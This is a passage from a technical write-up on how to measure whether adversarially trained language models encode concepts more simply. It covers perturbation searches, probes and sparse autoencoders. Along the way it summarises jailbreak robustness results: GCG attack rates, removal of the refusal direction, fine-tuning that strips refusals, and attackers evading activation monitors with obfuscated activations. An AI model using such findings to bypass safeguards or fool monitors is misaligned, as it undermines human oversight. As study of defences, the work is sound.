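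The robust model and its control should also be equally good at ordinary tasks. On MMLU, a test of exam-style multiple-choice questions, Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 control scored 63.9% and their adversarially trained version scored 61.3%. A model that has lost some knowledge may represent it less clearly, regardless of how adversarial training affected its concepts. One remedy is to save checkpoints throughout both training runs and compare a pair that predicts ordinary text equally well. Repeating the training from several random seeds also helps, because two runs of the same recipe differ somewhat.

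Benchmark scores can hide a loss of skill. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a version of Zephyr trained against GCG attacks refused the request "Tell me a story". It still scored well on benchmarks because the usual tests leave out the chat format that real users' messages have, and the model refused when that format was present. An experimenter who measures a harmless behaviour in such a model using the chat format may find that the behaviour is missing.

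### Searching for the smallest push

A test of the wider claim should use a harmless behaviour, because robust training targets refusal directly. Greater resistance in refusal is therefore expected and is only weak evidence about the rest of the model. One suitable prompt, from Janiak and colleagues' study of stable regions, is "He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he was", which their model continues with "late".

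The experimenter first chooses a layer and one or more tokens to push. Pushing only the last token of the prompt keeps the measurement simple. If the push covers several tokens, the result depends on how the lengths of the individual pushes are combined. Nine tokens with a limit of ε each allow a total length of up to 3ε, so a limit per token is not equivalent to the same limit on the whole prompt. Testing layers that the adversary did not perturb during training is also useful. If resistance rose only at the perturbed layers, the training may have produced a local defence without changing how the model represents things elsewhere.

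The behaviour then needs a score. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. A natural score is

$$s(h) = \text{logit}(\text{“late”}) - \max_{w\neq \text{“late”}} \text{logit}(w)$$

where *h* is the activation at the chosen layer. The model's top prediction is "late" as long as *s* is above zero. The search adds a perturbation δ to *h* and then works like the adversary's inner search during training, with step length η and norm limit ε:

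$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\,\frac{\nabla s(h+\delta)}{\lVert\nabla s(h+\delta)\rVert}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\Big)$$

The experimenter starts with a small ε and raises it until some push brings *s* to zero. Suppose the search fails at ε = 4 and succeeds at 8. The experimenter then tries 6, which succeeds, and 5, which fails, and reports 6.

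A rough formula helps in reading the result. If *s* changed at a constant rate, the smallest push would be

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \approx \frac{s(h)}{\lVert\nabla s(h)\rVert}$$

Dividing a score of 3 by a gradient norm of 0.5 gives a distance of 6. Training could raise the distance to 9 by increasing the score to 4.5, so that the model predicts "late" by a wider margin. It could also reduce the gradient norm by a third, so that the model responds less to any push. Because these are different changes, the experimenter should report the starting score and gradient norm alongside the distance. The experimenter should also repeat the whole measurement on a few hundred prompts for which both models make the same prediction, and report the median and the spread.

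### Comparing the push with other directions

The size of the smallest push that changes behaviour is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually to random directions. Yu and colleagues used this comparison to argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation. For each harmful request, they injected 99 random vectors of norm 1 and the refusal direction scaled to the same norm, and ranked all 100 by how far each moved the model towards complying. Refusal directions computed from the last few layers ranked close to the top.

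The refusal direction may be close to the worst direction, the one that changes behaviour with the shortest push, but beating random directions does not show this. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. The closest of 99 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.04 with the worst direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 would beat nearly all of them, yet if the score changed at a constant rate, it would need a push ten times as long as the worst direction does. Comparing the refusal direction with the result of a gradient search would show whether it is close to the worst case.

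Random directions are still useful for showing how unusually effective the direction of the smallest push is. By the same arithmetic, a random push has to be dozens of times longer to change behaviour. Random noise of equal norm is therefore a mild treatment in the control arm described earlier, because it has only a small component along the directions that most affect behaviour.

A concept direction makes a more informative comparison. An experimenter can build one from the average difference between matched prompts, in the way Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built their gender direction. Janiak and colleagues offer another option in their method of moving an activation along the straight line to the activation of another prompt. If *A* is the activation for the prompt ending in "he was" and *B* the one for the same prompt ending in "he had", the intermediate points are

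$$h(\alpha) = A + \alpha\,(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At α = 1 the model predicts "been", so the prediction must change somewhere along the path. If *B* lies 40 units from *A* and the change comes at α = 0.5, a push of length 20 is enough to change the prediction. Unlike most perturbed activations, the end of this path corresponds to a sentence someone could write.

### Why the search can only overestimate

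As with DeepFool, a successful push of length 6 shows only that the smallest successful push is at most 6, and the failure at 5 does not rule out a successful push shorter than 6.

As already described, outputs stay almost flat near a model's real activations and then change abruptly. Suppose that the score along some direction depends on the distance *t* as

$$s(t) = 3 - \frac{6}{1+e^{-(t-5)/0.5}}$$

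The score starts at almost exactly 3, passes zero at *t* = 5, and ends near −3. Its slope at the start is only about −0.0005, so the formula from the previous part gives about 5,500 as the smallest push needed, although a push of 5 is enough. A search with steps proportional to the gradient would hardly move. Fixed-length steps would avoid this problem, but they may go the wrong way because rounding errors can change the direction of such a small gradient.

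Janiak and colleagues give another reason to distrust the local slope. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates (values that control how much of a signal passes through) changed sign. The slope at the starting point reflects only the initial state of those gates.

Adversarial training can make this worse. If it widens the flat areas without moving the boundaries away, the gradient search will fail more often and the reported norm will rise, although equally short pushes still work. The model would look more resistant only because the search had become less effective. Several checks can expose this:

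- **Compare the search with known successes.** The path from *A* to *B* changes the prediction at a length of 20 in the example. If the gradient search reports more than 20, it has failed.
- **Reuse pushes from the control.** Both models come from the same checkpoint, so a push found in one may also work in the other. If the control's push changes the robust model's prediction at a shorter length than the search found there, the search has failed.
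- **Start far away.** Beginning at *B*, or at a point well outside the flat area, and shortening the push while the new prediction holds avoids the region where gradients vanish.
- **Use more steps and more starting points.** The reported norm should settle as the effort grows. If it keeps falling, the search was too weak.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why many starting points are needed. For each harmful request, they tested hundreds of directions at the same fixed length. With 512 directions, an average of 148 made Llama 3 8B comply and 267 made Mistral 7B comply, even though the average cosine between directions was about 0.1 or less. If harmless behaviours work the same way, the smallest push is one of many that lead out of a region in different directions. Training that blocks one of them may leave others open at nearly the same distance.

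### How scale distorts the norm

A model's activations have no natural unit. In the earlier example, the activation is (4, 3), the later layers read it with the weights (0.6, 0.8), and the behaviour changes when the score falls from 4.8 to 2.8. The smallest push that changes the behaviour has norm 2. If we double the activation to (8, 6) and halve the weights to (0.3, 0.4), the score is still 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8, and every output of the model is the same. But the smallest push is now (−2.4, −3.2), which has norm 4, so the model appears twice as resistant when we measure by the raw norm.

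Dividing by the norm of the activation corrects this case but fails in others. The table compares four versions of the same two-number model, all with identical outputs. The last column gives each entry of the push divided by that entry's spread, which is how much the entry typically varies between inputs. In the original version, both entries have a spread of 1.

| Version | Activation | Reading weights | Smallest push | Push ÷ activation norm | Smallest push in units of spread |
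|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Everything doubled | (8, 6) | (0.3, 0.4) | 4.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| First entry times 10 | (40, 3) | (0.06, 0.8) | 2.49 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| 10 added to the first entry | (14, 3) | (0.6, 0.8), cut-off raised by 6 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 2.00 |

If the size of the push is divided by the activation's norm, multiplying the first entry by 10 makes the model look much more fragile, because that entry then dominates the norm. Adding a constant to every activation has a similar effect because it lengthens them all without making them easier to tell apart. Only the measurement in units of spread is the same in all four versions.

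The general form of that measurement is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and which entries vary together. This norm stays the same under any invertible linear change of the activations, provided that the next weights compensate. The price is that estimating Σ in 4,096 dimensions takes far more than 4,096 sample activations, and the estimate is least reliable for the directions that vary least, which have the largest influence on the result. Dividing each entry by its own spread is cheaper, but corrects only for rescaling of single entries.

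Casper and colleagues were also concerned that different entries of a hidden layer may have quite different ranges, so they trained with a normalised distance as well as the ordinary one. They saw no clear difference in the results, but still described the perturbation's size as hard to interpret or to choose on principle. When comparing a robust model with its control, it is sensible to report three numbers: the raw norm, the norm relative to the typical distance between the activations of unrelated prompts, and the norm in units of spread. If only the raw norm rises, scale is the likely explanation.

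Doubling activations in a transformer is easier than the example suggests. Each later layer first normalises the residual stream, dividing out its overall size, so the layer receives the same values whether or not the stream has doubled. But the outputs that later layers add to the stream would count for half as much unless they were doubled too.

Latent adversarial training with a fixed norm limit allows this. If the layers before the perturbed one learn to produce longer activations, the same ε becomes a relatively smaller disturbance, and the loss under attack goes down. None of the training objectives described above directly penalises longer activations, although the training on ordinary conversations limits how far the outputs can drift. Longer activations don't help in the same way under the refusal-feature training of Yu and colleagues, because it removes the component entirely, whatever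 its length.

Training a model with circuit breakers can change its activation norms considerably. Zou and colleagues gave the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B the beginning of a harmful answer and compared its activations with those of the original model. From the tenth layer onwards, where they had begun to apply the rerouting loss, the directions diverged sharply and the norms changed too. They write that norms "often dramatically increase" once the circuit breaker takes effect, although nothing in their training controls the norms directly. The rerouting loss uses the cosine between the two models' activations, which does not depend on length, so the trained model's activation can grow without limit as long as it stays at a right angle to the original. Some related methods push harmful activations towards a random vector that is deliberately long.

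One of their tests adds a fixed multiple of a harmfulness-related direction at ten layers, and its success rate on Llama 3 fell from 91.2% to 8.7% after training. Wherever the activations had grown, the same multiple was a relatively smaller push, so part of that fall could be due to scale. The retain loss keeps both the direction and the length of activations close to the original on ordinary text, so a harmless behaviour should be less affected by this artefact. An experimenter still has to check, and should compute the typical norm on the same kind of prompt as the one under test.

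### Resistance that ordinary training already produces

Language models acquire some resistance to perturbation without adversarial training. Janiak and colleagues also ran their test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, moving the activation after the first layer. In a randomly initialised network, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. As training went on, the output stayed flat for longer and then jumped, and the jump was also steeper in larger models. They measured this by the steepest slope along the path, which is a useful complement to the minimum norm because a boundary can become sharper without moving, and the norm does not detect that change.

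Their results also varied with the layer and the model. When they repeated the test after the seventh layer of a 1.5-billion-weight model, the curve was smoother than after the first layer but still jumped clearly in the middle. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Xhonneux and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both trained robust versions of Gemma models, and a change in one of these may therefore mean something different from the same change in a Llama model.

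Pretraining already produces flat regions, so the comparison should test whether the adversary made them wider than those of the matched control. There seems to be no published measurement of this for a LAT model on a harmless behaviour. The robustness figures in these papers are mostly success rates of attacks on safety training. Those rates depend heavily on the attack, so a claim that one model is more robust than another has to specify the kind of push. On Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues found the targeted LAT model somewhat more resistant to GCG than their own model (9.1% against 13.3% attack success). But when they removed the refusal direction, the LAT model gave harmful answers 45.0% of the time and theirs 10.4%, which is unsurprising because they had trained their model against exactly that removal.

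Resistance to vector perturbations also doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma models' loss under embedding attacks and their loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 suggests that this correlation comes from about four models, so it supports a link between the two kinds of robustness within one family and one training method, but little beyond that.

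Of the comparisons based on the norm, comparing directions is the most relevant to meaning. Suppose that, after correcting for scale, the smallest push that changes behaviour is 6 in the control and 9 in the robust model, while the push towards a natural alternative such as "he had" grows from 20 to 30. The robust model is then less sensitive by the same factor in both directions, which gives no evidence that it treats concepts differently. If the push towards "he had" instead stays at 20 while the smallest push grows to 9, the model has lost sensitivity mainly to changes that no ordinary sentence produces. Srinivas and colleagues associated that pattern with more readable gradients in image networks.

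The pattern would still be indirect evidence, because the experimenter chose the alternative sentence and the measurement shows only that the model still responds to the difference between two prompts. A direction that separates "he was" from "he had" might combine grammar, word frequency and the expectation of lateness in a way no single name describes. Recording what the model predicts after the smallest effective push would help interpret that push's length. If the prediction changes from "late" to another sensible continuation, the push has probably crossed into a neighbouring region that real text also reaches. If the model produces nonsense, the push has damaged the computation, and its length is weak evidence of how the model separates meanings.

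## Testing how simply probes can read a concept

The length of a perturbation gives little information about what the activations encode, which probes test more directly. The main question for concept-likeness is how simple a probe can be while still predicting well whether a concept is present.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose the concept is "this request is harmful". The experimenter runs several hundred labelled requests through the model and saves the activation *h* at one layer and one token of each. A linear probe then computes

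$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where *p(h)* is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training adjusts the weights *w* (one per entry of the activation) and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. The score has to come from requests that played no part in training, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Besides accuracy, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

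Probe training usually penalises large weights, so the result depends on the scale of the activations. If a robust model's activations are ten times as long as another model's, its probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which makes the usual squared penalty a hundredth as large. Dividing each activation entry by its spread before training removes most of this effect.

The choice of examples affects what a probe detects. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses a probe for names of politicians. The probe may detect anything political if the non-politician examples are all names of other people, or people in general if those examples are random words.

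Word choice alone can also separate harmful from harmless requests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.992 at separating the harmful requests of AdvBench from the ordinary instructions of Alpaca. A probe's score of 0.99 on those sets is therefore not evidence about the model. To reduce this problem, the researchers took 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset, where the word-frequency classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.834 to 0.846. A probe's margin over such a classifier is more informative than its raw score.

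### Limiting the probe to *k* neurons

An ordinary linear probe can combine thousands of entries, so it may succeed even when the concept is spread thinly over all of them. A sparse probe can use at most *k*. Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to neurons, meaning the individual entries of the vector inside a layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Their procedure first keeps the neurons whose average value differs most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, and repeats with a smaller *k*. For very small *k*, an exact search can find the best subset. A new probe trained on the surviving neurons gives the final score, for which they use

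$$F_1 = \frac{2\,PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision *P* is the share of flagged examples that have the property, and the recall *R* is the share of examples with the property that the probe flags. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons respond to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French.

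The experimenter then plots the score against *k*. In an invented example, one model represents a concept by shifting 16 neurons by one standard deviation each, with independent noise, and another shifts a single neuron by four standard deviations. If the two classes are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve, the best probe's accuracy is Φ(*D*/2), where *D* is the distance between the class centres in standard deviations and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. For a probe that reads *k* of the 16 neurons, *D* is √*k*.

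| Neurons allowed (*k*) | Concept spread over 16 neurons | Concept in one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 98% |
| 4 | 84% | 98% |
| 16 | 98% | 98% |

An unrestricted probe scores 98% on both models. Only the curve of accuracy against the number of neurons the probe can use shows that reading the concept takes 16 neurons in one model and one in the other.

Rotating the activations turns either model into the other, so *k* is meaningful only if there is a reason to count along particular axes. Gurnee and colleagues probed feed-forward neurons because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful. The entries of the residual stream have no such special status. There, the experimenter can count SAE features instead, but each model then needs its own autoencoder, and a fall in *k* might come from the autoencoder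 rather than the model.

One concept is also too small a sample for comparing a robust model with its control. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average, but some properties gained dedicated neurons as models grew, others split into finer properties, and many barely changed. The comparison should therefore cover dozens of concepts and report how *k* changed for each.

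### Selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a second task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the difference

$$S = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

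On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Judged by accuracy alone, the two probes would have looked equally good. Accuracy can also rank layers in the wrong order. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

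As an invented example, suppose we train a probe on each model to read the concept "this word names an animal". In the matched control, the probe scores 92% on the real labels and 70% on random ones, so selectivity is 22 points. In the robust model, it scores 93% and 62%, so selectivity is 31 points. Of the 9-point gain, 8 points come from the random labels becoming harder to learn, and only 1 comes from better reading of the concept.

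That can happen because the random labels depend on which word is present, so an activation that clearly identifies the word contains everything needed to look up its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, although the probe was expected to have little capacity to learn a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot already be present in the representation. Embedding-space adversarial training could plausibly blur word identity, since it rewards a model for treating slightly different embeddings alike. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is too generous for comparing two models unless the accuracies on real and random labels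 are reported alongside selectivity.

Whole requests need a different control, because if every request gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new requests, and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which intermediate states of a reasoning chain succeed when transplanted. States early in the chain succeed more often, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. Another control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 main probes had positive selectivity, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B. For harmful requests, an experimenter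 could assign random labels to topics or opening phrases.

### Linear against non-linear probes

An activation can contain a concept in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, if a concept is present at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly, but a small network with a hidden layer can classify all four. If a non-linear probe does much better than a linear one, the model may encode the concept non-linearly, or the experimenter may have defined the concept badly, as with the white and black stones in Othello.

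The extra layer also makes memorising easier. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for the simpler one. But it scored even higher on random labels, at 93.0%, so the 3.3-point gap is weak evidence of non-linear structure. On part-of-speech tagging, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

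An experimenter should compare the robust model with its control using non-linear probes of several hidden-layer sizes. If the gap between linear and non-linear probe scores is smaller in the robust model at every size, and probes trained on random labels score similarly on both models, the robust model probably encodes the concept more linearly than the control does.

### Why an accurate probe is compatible with any resistance

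Suppose a probe's scores centre on +*m* for harmful requests and −*m* for harmless ones, each with spread *s*. If the weights *w* have length 1, a typical request lies a distance *m* from the probe's boundary. The accuracy is Φ(*m*/*s*), which is 97.7% when *m* = 2 and *s* = 1. If training multiplies every activation by 5, *m* becomes 10 and *s* becomes 5, so the distance to the boundary grows fivefold while the accuracy stays at 97.7%.

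Measuring distances in units of spread removes this effect, but accuracy is still a poor guide to resistance. A test on a few hundred prompts will give 100% accuracy whether *m*/*s* is 4 or 6. More importantly, the later layers determine where the behaviour changes, and that point need not be the probe's boundary. If a typical harmful request scores 2 and the model stops refusing below 1.5, a push of 0.5 along the probe's direction is enough. If the model stops refusing below −8, the push must be 10, even though the probe and its accuracy are the same.

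Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which cut refusal from over 90% to 6% or less. A probe trained on the original model and applied unchanged still generally ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995. But with its original cut-off, the probe was no better than 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests, because fine-tuning had shifted the scores of all prompts together. AUROC cannot detect this shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. An experimenter comparing a robust model with its starting checkpoint should therefore test the old probe with its old cut-off and also train a new probe.

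### What the starting checkpoint already contains

A probe's high score on a safety-trained model may have little to do with the safety training. In the same study, Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models without safety training and on their chat versions, using identical input tokens. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat versions. The chat version scored higher in every comparison, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.944 and 0.972, so the base model already had about 94% of the chat model's advantage over guessing.

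A high probe score on an adversarially trained chat model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training. The score has to be higher than both the starting checkpoint's and the matched control's, since the control's score may have risen from the extra refusal training alone.

The direction that represents a concept can change without the concept becoming easier or harder for a probe to read. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests, trained on base models from four families, kept a similar AUC on two successors of each, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were probably detecting alarming wording in part.

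*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions in five Llama and Qwen models, with no distinct region for safety. This finding is compatible with an accurate probe, despite the apparent conflict with the results above, because the overlap measure compares the main directions along which two sets of vectors extend, not whether a probe can separate them. Suppose that harmful prompts produce the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), and harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both sets extend along the same two directions, so the overlap is complete, yet checking whether the first entry exceeds 2 separates them perfectly. The finding does give reason to doubt that anyone can remove harmfulness without damaging other abilities.

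### Probing the concept and the behaviour apart

Most chat models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe for harmfulness may be detecting refusal instead. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful requests, of which the model refuses 90, and 100 harmless ones, of which it refuses 10. A probe that detects only refusal will label 180 of the 200 correctly and seem to detect harmfulness with 90% accuracy. If the model refused half of the requests in each category, the same probe would score 50%.

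Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly resembled other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they resembled accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So the activations seem to group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request, and by refusal just before the reply.

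Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each token by subtracting average activations. On Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. To test whether the directions also had different effects, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Shifting a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when they shifted the activations along the refusal direction, even though the same shift made the model refuse ordinary requests.

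The separation is cleaner in some models than in others. When used as a detector, the harmfulness signal caught 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% of those Llama 3 had accepted and 54.6% for Qwen2.

For an adversarially trained model, this means training separate probes for harmfulness and refusal and testing each at both tokens. People supply the harmfulness labels, but the refusal labels must come from each model's own replies. A very robust model may accept almost no harmful requests, which leaves one of the four combinations of harmfulness and refusal nearly empty. The experimenter can still compare harmless requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. If only the refusal probe improves, the training has made refusal easier to read, but there is no evidence that the model's representation of harmfulness has become clearer.

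### What has been probed so far

The closest published test used BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, fine-tuned it on four text-classification tasks, with and without perturbations of the embeddings. They then trained linear probes to read grammar from the last layer, and the adversarially trained model did better than the ordinary fine-tuned one on every task. The largest difference was in models trained to classify film reviews, where the probe identified the word that each word depends on with the following accuracy:

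| Model | Accuracy of the linear probe |
|---|---|
| Original BERT | 79.29% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.59% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 74.19% |

The adversarially trained model scored 7.6 points above its control but 5.1 below the original model, so adversarial training mainly limited the damage from fine-tuning. Non-linear probes gave the same ranking at every size tested. The one small exception was at the eighth layer, where one adversarially trained model beat the original by 1.4 points.

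Ebrahimi and colleagues used no random-label controls. They also chose the perturbation size by its effect on one of their grammar tests, a choice that favours models that keep their grammar. Part of speech and sentence structure are nameable properties, but results about them may not carry over to a concept like harmfulness.

Work on newer robust models used probes for purposes other than measuring how simply a model encodes a concept. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that attackers could evade monitors reading the activations of a LAT model and of a circuit-breaker model, which shows how well a monitor survives attack. Zou and colleagues tested harmfulness probes as an alternative defence to circuit breakers. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 Small with and without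 embedding attacks on the same data in the same order. The two models are an ideal pair for probing, but his main measures include no probe. Abbas and colleagues report that harmful and harmless activations in Llama 2 7B were less separable after LAT, a result that bears mainly on steering.

No published study seems to compare a LAT or embedding-trained text generator with its matched control on probe selectivity, on accuracy against *k*, or on the gap between linear and non-linear probes. All three tests need little compute, because the models are small enough for one graphics processor and a probe trains in seconds or minutes once the activations are saved.

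If such a study found higher selectivity because the probes predicted the real labels more accurately, it would show that concepts had become easier to read linearly, but not that the model uses the directions the probes found.

If *k* fell while unrestricted accuracy stayed the same, this would show that the same information had moved into fewer neurons or SAE features, as the superposition argument predicts. But *k* can also fall because the network has lost other concepts. If robust training makes a network drop weak features, as in Elimadi's toy models, the remaining concepts may become easier to isolate. The experimenter should therefore include rare concepts in the test and report every concept whose unrestricted accuracy fell.

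If resistance rose and the probes showed no change, that would be evidence against the wider claim, provided the probes had room to improve. There is almost no room if probes already read the concept from the control with 99% accuracy. Smaller *k*, fewer training examples or a harder concept would leave more. *Representation Noising* (2024) comes close to such a result, although its defence is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning, not pushes to activations. In one of its more resistant settings, the average accuracy of linear harmfulness probes across layers was only 0.003 lower than in the original model.

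## Comparing sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from a model's activations without labels, so it may reveal changes that nobody anticipated, whereas a probe can only test a concept that the experimenter thought of in advance. However, as with sparse probing of SAE features, the robust model and its control each need their own SAE, and using separate SAEs can itself create differences.

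### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature values *z*, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation of the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets most of the values to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature, and training keeps its length at 1. In the basic version, training minimises

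$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation and the second adds up the sizes of the feature values. Take the activation (4, 3) from earlier. The SAE can rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with values 4 and 3, or from the single direction (0.8, 0.6) with value 5. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ in one case and 5λ in the other. If activations often point along (0.8, 0.6), training will tend to give that direction its own feature. Researchers hope that such directions are the ones the language model itself uses. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning.

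The sparsity penalty makes two models hard to compare. If one model's activations are twice as large, the squared error grows fourfold but the penalty only doubles, so the same penalty coefficient λ allows more active features. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs avoid this by letting the experimenter set the sparsity directly. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest values for each token, while BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of *k* per token over a batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

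### What people mean by a clean SAE

The most common measure is reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity. The number of active features per token, usually written L0, has to be the same in both SAEs because an SAE that can use more features can reconstruct activations more accurately. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, call the relation between sparsity and error necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. They point out that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything with one active feature per token by storing every activation as a separate entry, which would give no insight.

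A raw error also depends on how much the activations vary. Explained variance corrects for this:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. If the control's error is 1.16 and its variance is 10, the SAE explains 88.4% of the variance. If the robust model's error is 1.13 and its variance is 9, the SAE explains only 87.4%, although the raw error is lower.

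Another measure, loss recovered, puts the rebuilt activation back into the language model and checks how well the model still predicts text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here *H*orig is the model's ordinary loss, *H*\* its loss with the rebuilt activations, and *H*₀ its loss with the activations set to zero. This measure is risky for robust models because the SAE's error is itself a perturbation. Suppose the control and the robust model both have an ordinary loss of 3 and a loss of 8 with zeros, and their SAEs make errors of equal size. If the error raises the control's loss to 3.5 but the robust model's only to 3.2, the control scores 90% and the robust model 96%. The difference in scores is then due entirely to the robust model's resistance to perturbation, not to its features.

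A dead feature never activates over a long stretch of text, often millions of tokens. Dead features leave part of the dictionary unused, so two SAEs of the same nominal size can have different numbers of features in use.

Feature absorption is harder to spot. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mammals and another for pigs, so the word "pig" should activate both. Training can reduce the number of active features by adding the mammal direction to the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature off whenever the text is about pigs. The SAE still reconstructs the activation accurately, but the feature labelled "mammal" now means "mammal, except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues test for absorption using the first letters of words, looking for cases where the main feature for "starts with S" stays off and another feature makes up for it. They found that absorption was usually worse in larger dictionaries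 and milder when more features could be active.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, show that an SAE's features can become cleaner while its reconstruction gets worse. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, while replacing random tokens in the text with "...". When they replaced half of the tokens, the SAEs' absorption score improved from 86.1 to 89.6 (higher is better), but explained variance fell from 72.2% to 69.5%.

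Researchers also count the features active on a particular task by running a set of prompts through the model and listing every feature that activates at the relevant tokens. A shorter list leaves fewer features to inspect. It could mean that the model solves the task more simply, or that its activations contain less information about the prompts.

### How much noise the scores contain

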